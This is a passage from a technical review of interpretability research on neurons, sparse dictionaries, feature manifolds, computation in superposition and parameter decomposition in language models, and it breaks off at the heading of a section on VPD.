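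Two texts that look unrelated can therefore belong to the same mode if the neuron handles them the same way. Most neurons had a single mode, or had one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways.

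A judge model read a description of a neuron and a passage, then predicted whether the neuron would fire. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is a fairly easy comparison. A description that covers two unrelated things, such as "Korean text or HTTP requests", would also do well, so a good score shows that the description is accurate but not that the neuron has only one meaning.

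In the simulation test, a model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token. Tigges and colleagues switched the neuron off, which harmed the language model, and then substituted the estimated activations. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Simulation is a harder test than prediction because the timing and strength have to be about right. Errors count only if they affect the language model.

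A model used the descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that only summarised known examples would be unlikely to make this possible. The V-shape reading needs the same kind of check, although a text that strongly activates one mode provides no evidence about the others.

### Larger models need more neurons

All of these sparsity results come from one model. In a reply, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The test fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model must keep per token. In all four families of dense models (ones without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number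 of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number that the model needed still rose:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The largest Gemma 3 has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer. That is a lot to read for one token, even if every neuron has a perfect description. This count doesn't contradict the claim that individual neurons have one job, because the test only counts neurons without checking what they mean. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to check the 90% figure.

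The reply also questions how much of the Qwen3.6 result is due to the experts. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched, and when its neurons are included in the total, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

The router may also make neurons look cleaner than they are. If it sends an expert mostly punctuation, a neuron in that expert has little chance to respond to anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups from k-means, a standard method for clustering similar vectors. The neurons looked almost as selective with these groups, so sorting the tokens produced much of the apparent cleanness. inneratom-ai did not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where a token's identity has much less influence on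 which expert it goes to, so the concern may not apply there.

Sorting could also account for part of the result in *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), which found that expert neurons are less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, and that the difference is larger when each token uses a smaller fraction of the experts. Whether the neuron or the router does the selecting may not matter much to someone studying the network as it runs, but it does matter for the claim that neurons in general are clean, because dense models have no router.

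### Judging a neuron by what it adds

The studies so far are mostly about what makes a neuron fire, while Shone and Dunlap look at what it contributes when it does. A neuron's output weights form one fixed vector, so it can respond to many different inputs and still add the same thing each time.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fires on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to output "John". The neuron looks clearly polysemantic when judged only by its inputs, and an existing automated description of when it fires does not mention the name.

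Shone and Dunlap read output vectors with the J-lens, a linear map that translates a vector inside the network into the words it makes more likely. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So a fact can be spread over many neurons while each one remains readable.

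This is a more lenient standard than asking for one meaning on the input side. The program and the evangelist share only a name, and a researcher can't tell from this neuron which of them the model is representing. The 1% figure also depends on the lens, because a noisy lens could hide a neuron's second concept or show one that isn't there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the J-lens averages slopes (how much later values change when earlier ones do) over many token positions, and very noisy slopes at some positions corrupt the average. Their improved version works mostly by discarding the groups of activations that give poor readouts.

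Neurons chosen partly by their outputs also have practical uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to detect harmful text without training. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding neurons' output vectors to the residual stream changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

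### Circuits made of neurons

An earlier study, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), had already compared neurons directly with SAE latents. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, first released the work in November 2025. They asked how many neurons a model needs for a particular task, mainly choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents".

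They gave each neuron a score by multiplying two numbers: how much its activation changes between "The parents" and "The parent", and how strongly the gap between the model's scores for "are" and "is" depends on that activation. They kept the neurons with the highest scores and fixed all the others at their average activations. The measure of success was

faithfulness = (gap with the circuit − gap with nothing) / (gap with the whole model − gap with nothing)

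where "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. If the gap is 4 for the whole model, 0 with nothing and 3.8 with the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95. Arora and colleagues also checked the reverse, that the model loses its preference when the circuit's own neurons are at their averages.

In Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons per token, circuits of about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect results. Circuits made of SAE latents were about the same size. Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they used an MLP layer's output vector, whose axes have no special meaning, instead of its neurons' activations. Switching to the activations made neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, and estimating each neuron's influence more accurately closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

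This count of 200 neurons isn't directly comparable to the 286,000 in Gemma 3. The 200 preserve the choice between two forms of a verb when every other neuron is held at its average, while the 286,000 preserve the model's predictions in general when the others are set to zero.

Arora and colleagues then traced how the chat version of the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. The circuit had 257 neurons. They picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Researchers at Anthropic had used a kind of transcoder to find matching groups in another model. When Arora and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing any group except "state" altered the top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched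 the answer from the capital to the state.

These interventions are strong evidence that some individual neurons have a clear role in the model's reasoning. They are weaker evidence about the typical neuron, because the researchers selected 23 out of 257 neurons for their clear descriptions. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

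### Training networks to have cleaner neurons

If neurons are the right units, it may be possible to make them cleaner during training. An early attempt was the softmax linear unit (SoLU), which Anthropic researchers presented in June 2022 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, their research site. SoLU replaces the usual nonlinearity with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where softmax turns a layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for larger values. If one of four neurons has the value 4 and the others have 0, the result is about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If all four have the value 2, which is a vector of the same length, the result is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). So a signal concentrated in one neuron passes almost unchanged, while a signal spread over four loses three quarters of its strength.

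More neurons then seemed to match concepts that people understand, but the model performed much worse. An extra normalisation step restored most of the performance. That step also scales weak activations back up, so the network may still have been passing on weak signals spread across many neurons. It was therefore unclear whether the network had stopped using superposition or whether the superposition had become harder to detect.

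OpenAI took a different approach by restricting the connections between neurons. Its *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) points out that an ordinary network is a dense web of connections that no one can easily decipher. Clean neurons don't solve this, because each one may still receive signals from thousands of others. *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes small transformers trained so that most weights are exactly zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed every part of the model that the task didn't require.

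One task was to close a string in code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the remaining circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind and another distinguishes single from double. An attention layer then copies this information to the end of the string.

For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They doubt that anyone will train frontier models this way, and hope instead to build a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

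## The view that features are shapes and not single directions

Neurons and latents each represent a single direction with a single strength. That suits a variable such as "this text is French", but it suits the day of the week less well. Sunday comes before Monday as well as after Saturday, so a circle can put all seven days next to their neighbours and a straight line can't. Some researchers therefore think that many features are circles, curves or higher-dimensional surfaces, which they loosely call manifolds. If so, a list of separate directions splits a single feature into many pieces.

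Much of the recent work on shapes comes from Goodfire, where Cammarata, who defends neurons, also works. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) began in May by arguing that shapes inside networks mirror the structure of the world, with weekdays on a circle and colours on a surface of hue, saturation and lightness. Three later posts covered how to steer a model along such shapes, how a model calculates with them, and whether sparse autoencoders can recover them.

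### Days and months on a circle

A point on a circle has two coordinates, so why not count each coordinate as a feature? Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, answer this with a definition. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

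- The parts are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be.
- The parts never occur together, as with breeds of dog, where each breed could have its own direction.

A circle is irreducible because its coordinates depend on each other however we turn the axes (if one is 1, the other must be 0), and no straight line contains a large share of its points. Real activations never satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close each candidate came.

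To find candidate multidimensional features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions and rebuilt activation vectors from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the vectors rebuilt from three of the 1,000 groups formed circles, which showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in calendar order. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, on the combined measure of irreducibility. The researchers could interpret few of the other groups, and they don't know whether interpretable multidimensional features are rare or their search missed them.

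They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions. At the word for the starting day, they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation vector from a prompt about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle. GPT-2 has the circles too but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

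These interventions show that a model reads the starting day from a circle, but not that it adds days by moving around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition instead. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activations into an unrelated addition problem, the model output the full sum from the month problem (or that sum plus 100, for unknown reasons) more than 60% of the time. On a circle of twelve months, 14 and 2 are the same point, so moving around it would not have kept them distinct. The same 28 neurons in one layer add months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers.

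The sums lie on circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits decimal numbers. So the model does calculate with circular features, but not in the way one would expect from the calendar circles.

### Counting characters along a curve

In a better-understood case, the shape explains how the calculation works. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where a new line starts in text wrapped to a fixed width. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, although its input consists only of tokens.

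Ten latents track the character count, each over its own range. For example, one fires between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. The average activation vectors for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The ten latents lie along this curve, and blending the two or three active ones reproduces it closely.

A linear readout can predict the count with an R² of 0.985, but placing all 150 counts along a single direction would either crowd them together or make some vectors very long. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable, with vectors of similar length.

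The curve also lets the model compare the count with the line width, which lies on a similar curve. An attention head measures how well two vectors match after applying a linear map to each. One head rotates the curves so that they match when the count is slightly below the width, which raises their maximum cosine similarity from about 0.25 to nearly 1. If both quantities lay on single directions, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing instead of peaking near the end of the line. Other heads use different offsets, and together the heads give a precise estimate of the characters remaining.

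Gurnee and colleagues replaced the six-dimensional part of the activations with its average for another count, which changed whether the model started a new line. Removing that part had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports similar latents in open models, although automatically generated descriptions of these latents often missed their role in counting.

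Gurnee and colleagues see the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. They found the curve through the latents, and might not have known to look for it otherwise. But a description in terms of latents has many more parts and interactions, and they call the extra work this creates a "complexity tax".

### A circle in a sparse dictionary

A small calculation shows where the extra parts come from. Suppose a network's activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and a dictionary has n latents whose directions are evenly spaced around it. If only one latent may be active, the best choice is the nearest one. A point at angle δ from that latent has a squared error of sin²δ, and averaging over the circle gives

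error = ½ − n sin(2π/n) / 4π

| Latents | Largest angle to the nearest latent | Average error, one active | Largest total strength, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45° | 0.182 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 22.5° | 0.050 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 11.25° | 0.013 | 1.02 |
| 32 | 5.6° | 0.003 | 1.00 |

Each doubling of the dictionary's size cuts the error roughly fourfold, but the network still stores only one angle, which the latents divide into narrower ranges. Someone who inspected the latents one by one could easily mistake each range for a new feature.

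If two latents can be active at once, four latents can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly, two for each axis because a ReLU allows only positive strengths. But many SAEs also penalise the total strength, and adding more latents can reduce that penalty. A point midway between two perpendicular latents needs a strength of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total, while a latent pointing straight at it needs only 1. Engels and colleagues use the same argument to explain why an SAE probably learns many latents around a circle when it could use just the axes.

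If the network instead produced only seven points on the circle, one for each day, seven latents would reconstruct them all exactly with one active at a time. An eighth latent would not improve the reconstruction.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a trained SAE can represent a shape. In "capture", a small, fixed group of latents acts as axes for the whole shape. In "shattering", each latent covers its own patch. In "dilution", many latents cover overlapping patches. On artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including spheres, helices and Möbius strips, SAEs came closest to capture with about four active latents. With fewer they shattered the shapes, and with more they diluted them.

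In Llama 3.1 8B, five SAE designs mostly diluted shapes such as those for colours, years and temperatures, using many more latents to reconstruct each shape than it has dimensions. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of temperature, where one latent fires for cold weather and another for extreme heat. For years, some latents respond to the last digit and so fire once a decade, while others indicate the decade. These descriptions are accurate, but none of them shows that the model arranges the years along a curve.

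### Continuous curves and separate points

Fitting a circle through a model's average activations for the seven days of the week doesn't show that the model uses the points between them. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, present evidence that it does. They fitted smooth curves through Llama 3.1 8B's average activations for days, months, letters and ages, then moved activations from one value to another. When they moved along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they moved in a straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. The straight path also took the outputs, on average, 2.8 times as far from the model's usual ones as the curve did.

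Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that the weekday circle is not continuous. Wurgaft and colleagues had intervened close to the output, whereas Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the circle in an early layer of the same model. The model's behaviour then changed in steps, slowly near each day and rapidly between days.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the gaps between days on the circle represent anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts the activation towards Tuesday, as if position on the circle represented time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but it was at most 6.3° for clock times, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02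 hours, whereas a push of the same size in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

When the text left the day uncertain, as in "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved along one day's direction towards the centre of the circle, so it did not fill the gaps between days either. In ordinary web text, the days formed seven clusters once Gupta and colleagues removed the part of each activation that came from the surrounding words.

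The weekday arrangement looks a lot like superposition, because seven directions share a plane and a weaker activation means a less certain day. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues and of Prieto and colleagues produced similar arrangements from separate features. A dictionary with a latent for each day would lose the calendar order but little else. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are discrete, so colours may differ. The character count seems a stronger case for a continuous curve, because ten broad, overlapping latents cover 150 values and the model compares positions along the curve.

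### Representations that are not linear

Circles and curves are compatible with a broad form of the linear representation hypothesis. A circle lies in a plane, combines with other features by addition, and has coordinates that a linear readout can recover. Engels and colleagues reject only the assumption that every feature is one-dimensional. Some other representations don't fit even the broad form of the hypothesis.

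In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained recurrent networks to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens. These networks read tokens one at a time and keep a running memory in a single vector. The smallest networks stored every token along the same directions but at a different scale for each position, much as the digits 4 and 7 could be stored as the single number 4.7. The second digit has no direction of its own, so reading it requires identifying and subtracting the first. The researchers call this an "onion" representation because one has to peel off the layers in turn.

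They tested it by trying to replace tokens in the stored vector, which should make the network repeat the altered sequence. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded under three assumptions about how the network stores tokens:

| Size of memory vector | Separate subspace for each token | Separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
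| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Ordinary training can therefore produce a representation that no list of directions describes. But the networks here are tiny and recurrent, and a linear description also works once they are large enough. The result is therefore weak evidence about how common onion representations are in large transformers.

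In November, Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, experimented on ordinary language models using steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If directions are features, a longer vector should produce more of the same effect, and the sum of two vectors should produce both effects. Hewitt trained a single direction that steers for a different task at each of four strengths, including writing with negative sentiment, and two vectors that each steer for their own task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated third one.

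One objection is that these vectors are unnatural, because gradient descent can search thousands of dimensions for any vector that gives the desired output, including ones that ordinary text never produces. If so, the experiments show how a model reacts to strange activations rather than how it stores features.

Hewitt replies that directions from SAEs, or from subtracting one average activation from another, have no better claim to be natural than trained vectors do. Averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd too, and trained vectors steer better while preserving text quality. Hewitt argues that anyone who relies on naturalness should define it and show that the definition rules out the counterexamples, but accepts that such a definition may exist and that some directions may behave linearly in some contexts.

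The challenge to define naturalness is fair, but good steering is weak evidence that a vector is natural, because the vectors were trained to steer well. Gupta and colleagues check whether ordinary text produces activations in the same region, which is one possible test of naturalness. Without such a test, Hewitt's results are stronger evidence against assuming that interventions scale and add up than against the claim that networks store features as directions. They are still a serious warning for anyone who uses steering to control a model.

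### Putting the pieces back together

Defenders of dictionaries can accept that some features are shapes. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that sparse coding can still find the local structure of a shape or multidimensional feature. The remaining problem is working out which latents belong to the same feature.

Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their directions. This works if the latents divide the shape finely. In the 32-latent circle above, neighbours have a similarity of 0.98, so a chain of similar latents links the whole circle. With four latents, neighbours are perpendicular and the method finds no group. When the method works, its result can be quite robust. The weekday circle it found in layer 8 of Mistral 7B also worked for interventions in layer 6, but a circle fitted directly to layer 8's activations on the weekday prompts had almost no effect in layer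 6.

Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by when they fire instead. They used an Ising model, which treats each latent as on or off and gives every pair a coupling that is positive if they tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. The model separately accounts for how often each latent fires and for indirect links through other latents. Strong positive couplings help group latents that act as axes of a shape, since these fire together, and strong negative couplings help group latents that cover separate patches of it.

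In Llama 3.1 8B, this method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as an unexpected one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. In a small test on three known shapes, the couplings and a simpler measure of joint firing separated the groups best, while cosine similarity failed. Bhalla and colleagues still consider the method a workaround, since latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

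Another option is to build the groups into the dictionary from the start. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) divides the latents into blocks and allows only a few blocks to be active at once. Latents within an active block can take any values, including negative ones, so a block of two can represent a whole circle. In InceptionV1, a single block tracked the rotation of curves, which had been split across several neurons or SAE latents. This result challenges the neuron view on its best-known example, the curve detectors.

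In the image model DINOv3, blocks with room for 16 dimensions rarely made effective use of more than four, and averaged between two and four. Fel and colleagues conclude that most concepts in such models have several dimensions. Because the blocks left most of their room unused, they probably weren't just filling the available space. But a block could also combine several one-dimensional features that often occur together, such as fur and ears, so the method may overstate how many features are shapes. Applying the reducibility test of Engels and colleagues to each block would help distinguish such combinations from single features with several dimensions.

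## The view that the units lie in the weights

Neurons, latents and curves all describe activations, but the weights turn one layer's activations into the next layer's. A dictionary can show that a model represents "Texas" in one layer and "Austin" in a later one, but not how the model computes the second from the first. Some researchers therefore look for a network's units in the weights.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, illustrate the idea with a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may involve many neurons in several layers, but they expect it to correspond to one pattern of weights, which they call a mechanism. The pattern is necessary when the fact is relevant, and removing it would have no effect the rest of the time. A neuron-by-neuron description of the network would also be accurate, but it would be needlessly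 long, and one neuron could take part in many mechanisms.

A transcoder describes a computation, but it is a separate function that researchers fit to an MLP layer's inputs and outputs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that such a substitute is hard to relate to the actual weights. That makes it harder to edit the weights precisely or predict what the network will do on unfamiliar kinds of input.

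### Computing more functions than there are neurons

The basic toy model of superposition only stores features and reads them back. A real layer also has to compute new features from the ones it receives. When it computes more new features than it has neurons, researchers call this computation in superposition.

The standard example is the logical AND, such as "French text about cooking" from "French" and "about cooking". If both features are either 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 when both are active and 0 otherwise. Doing this for every pair of 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, found a way to use far fewer when only a few features are active at once:

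1. Connect each neuron to a random selection of features, with a weight of 1 for each, and give it a bias of −1. The neuron then stays at zero until at least two of its features are active.
2. To check whether features A and B are both active, average the activations of all the neurons connected to both.
3. If both are active, each of these neurons gets at least 2 − 1 = 1, so the average is at least 1.
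4. If only A is active, a neuron fires only if it is also connected to some other active feature. Few of them are, so the average stays close to 0.

Suppose each of 10,000 neurons has a 5% chance of being connected to any given feature. Two features then share about 25 neurons. The readout for "A and B" is about 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 when A is active along with two unrelated features, and about 1.05 when A, B and one unrelated feature are active. So 10,000 neurons can compute almost half a million ANDs, with each neuron contributing to about 1,250 of them.

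These are averages, and some pairs will do worse. Hänni and colleagues prove a guarantee for every input with at most a fixed number of active features. The required width grows as a power of log n, where n is the number of features, divided by the square of the allowed error. This width is tiny for large enough n, but the power is high. Shi and colleagues calculate that the logarithmic factor is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. With an allowed error of 0.1, the formula gives about 2.5 × 10¹² neurons (up to an unknown constant), which is more than the 5 × 10¹¹ pairs of features. The theorem therefore doesn't establish any saving at realistic sizes, although the construction may work well there.

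The guarantee above also assumes that each input feature has its own axis. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, interference adds error to every neuron's input, and the required width grows roughly as √n. These errors would build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues alternate the computing layers with layers that round small errors away. A network of width d can then imitate a logical circuit about d^1.5 wide, ignoring logarithmic factors. In GPT-2, small changes to an activation vector often barely affect the output, which is weak evidence that real models correct errors. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites similar experiments on larger language models.

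Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights lets a linear readout recover every pairwise AND. Finding "French text about cooking" with a probe is therefore weak evidence that training produced this feature, or that any later layer uses it.

### Storing takes less room than computing

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) derive a lower bound on a layer's width by counting the tasks it might have to perform. For example, a layer might have to pass on n features in a new order. There are n! possible orders and each one needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(n!) bits. For a million features, that is about 18.5 million bits. If the layer is a single square matrix with 8 bits per weight, it needs at least about 1,520 neurons.

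The same reasoning applies to a layer that must compute any chosen list of N pairwise ANDs. The weights need on the order of N log N bits, which requires at least about √(N log N) neurons. So d neurons can compute at most about d²/log d new features, whereas d dimensions can store a number of sparse features exponential in d. A very large dictionary might therefore describe the features a layer could store, but the layer could compute only a small share of them. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of weights is a good guide to how many features a network can compute.

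They also construct networks that come close to this limit. For each AND, the network sends both inputs to a random group of neurons assigned to that output, and later steps remove the noise caused by overlaps between groups. They report that later work found the same routing in small trained networks. The construction allows only two active inputs, and the resources needed grow exponentially when it is extended to more.

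The lower bound holds even if the network gets some answers wrong, but it assumes a fixed number of layers and of bits per weight. It also applies only to a design that must be able to perform every task in the family. Shi and colleagues point out that it therefore doesn't contradict the construction of Hänni and colleagues, which uses fewer neurons than the bound seems to permit. The layer in that construction always computes all the pairs, so its weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute.

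### A disputed test on a trained network

These results are about weights that someone designed, and training might never find them. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a small network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs, a task they called compressed computation. The trained network had a lower loss than it would have without superposition, if it computed 50 of the functions and ignored the rest. They took this as evidence that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

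Bhagat and colleagues found a flaw in the training target, as Shi and colleagues recount. The network had a connection that carried the inputs past the neurons, through a set of random directions that weren't quite perpendicular. This made the task equivalent to computing

ReLU(x) + Mx

where M mixes a little of each input into the outputs for the others. The network's advantage seemed to come from fitting the extra term. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. They had only single training runs, though, and did not work out the full mechanism.

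In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the experiment without the flawed connection in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Heimersheim is an author of all three papers. With the usual squared error, the network computed only half of the functions. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well. Higher powers penalise large errors more heavily relative to small ones. For example, ten errors of 0.4 add up to more than a single error of 1 when squared (1.6 against 1), but to much less when raised to the fourth power (0.26 against 1).

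This solution looks like real computation in superposition. Each input activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 combinations. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activations onto the neurons of a second input, the strongest output was always the one for the second input. The solution that ignores half the functions had 28 times the loss. The network's outputs are systematically too low, which limits how much each active input affects the outputs for the other inputs.

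So training can produce computation in superposition, but whether it does depends on the loss. Language models train on neither of these losses and on far more varied tasks, so the experiment can't show whether training produces computation in superposition in them.

### Misleading connections between features

Even a perfect dictionary might not reveal how a network computes, because the connections between features can be misleading. The strength of a direct connection, called a virtual weight, is the overlap between the direction one feature writes to the residual stream and the direction another reads. If features share dimensions, unrelated ones overlap too. In the pentagon from the toy model, neighbouring directions overlap by 0.309, so anything that reads feature 2 appears to have a connection from feature 1.

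Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied such connections in a toy setting. Turner, Wu and Batson (August 2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, identified them in a trained transformer with one layer, 1,024 neurons and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They define interference weights as virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. When a transcoder with 4,096 latents replaces the MLP layer, the model has about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times its 2.9 million actual parameters.

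In one example, the model must complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" is to the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. An imperfect dictionary can't be the cause, because this weight connects an input token directly to an output token. The weight has little effect on the prediction because other paths through the model outweigh it.

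Turner and colleagues score virtual weights in two ways. *Effectiveness* estimates how much a weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight w from a token to an output, it is

½ × w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is 1 if the token is present and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability that the model gives to the output. A weight of 4 towards an output with a probability of 0.0001 contributes about 0.0008 each time the token appears. A weight of 2 towards an output with a probability of 0.3 contributes 0.42, about 500 times as much. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if its output is never plausible at that point.

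*Helpfulness* is how much removing a weight raises the model's loss on average, so a harmful weight has a negative score. It is the more direct measure, but a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so Turner and colleagues needed a billion tokens to estimate helpfulness for a random sample of weights.

The size of a virtual weight was a poor guide to its helpfulness. The vast majority of the most effective weights were helpful, while those of middling effectiveness were a mix of helpful and unhelpful. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss from 3.38 by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

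That still leaves tens of millions of weights to interpret in a tiny model. Preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would require keeping about 2.4% of the weights, or eight million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would help much, and suspect that the model needs a better set of units. Their transcoder had several polysemantic latents, so some of the density may come from the dictionary.

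### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition looks for units by splitting up the weights. Braun and colleagues set three requirements:

- The parts add up to the network's original weights.
- Only a few parts are necessary to reproduce the network's output on any one input.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) begins with a set of candidate parts, each the size of the whole network. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each part influences the output. It then runs the network with only the most influential parts and adjusts them so that the output matches the original network's. Further penalties push the parts to add up to the full weights and push each part to involve few directions and layers.

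On the toy model of superposition, APD found one part for each feature. It also found one part for each function in the compressed-computation network, but the dispute over that network makes the result harder to interpret. APD is impractical for language models because each part takes as much memory as the whole network, and estimating influence takes a separate backward pass for each of a language model's tens of thousands of outputs.

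A successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, uses much smaller parts. Each belongs to a single weight matrix and has the form uvᵀ, so it takes the input's dot product with v and outputs u scaled by the result. A matrix can have more of these parts than it has rows or columns, so the method can handle features in superposition. A neuron's input weights also have this form, with u pointing along the neuron's axis, so the method could find neurons if they were the right units.

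Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at Goodfire, developed the latest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). A helper network predicts how important each part is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the unimportant parts, fully or partly and in any combination, should not change the output. VPD tests this during training by removing random combinations and by searching for the combinations that change the output most.

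Testing every combination discourages the kind of splitting that wide dictionaries are prone to. Suppose a network copies a point on a circle from one layer to the next. Two parts are enough, one for each axis. A decomposition could instead use 32 parts, one for each of 32 evenly spaced directions, and mark only the part nearest the point as important. That would give almost the right answer as long as the other 31 were off. But VPD also turns unimportant parts on, and a neighbour 11.25° away would add nearly a second copy of the point.

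### VPD on a language model

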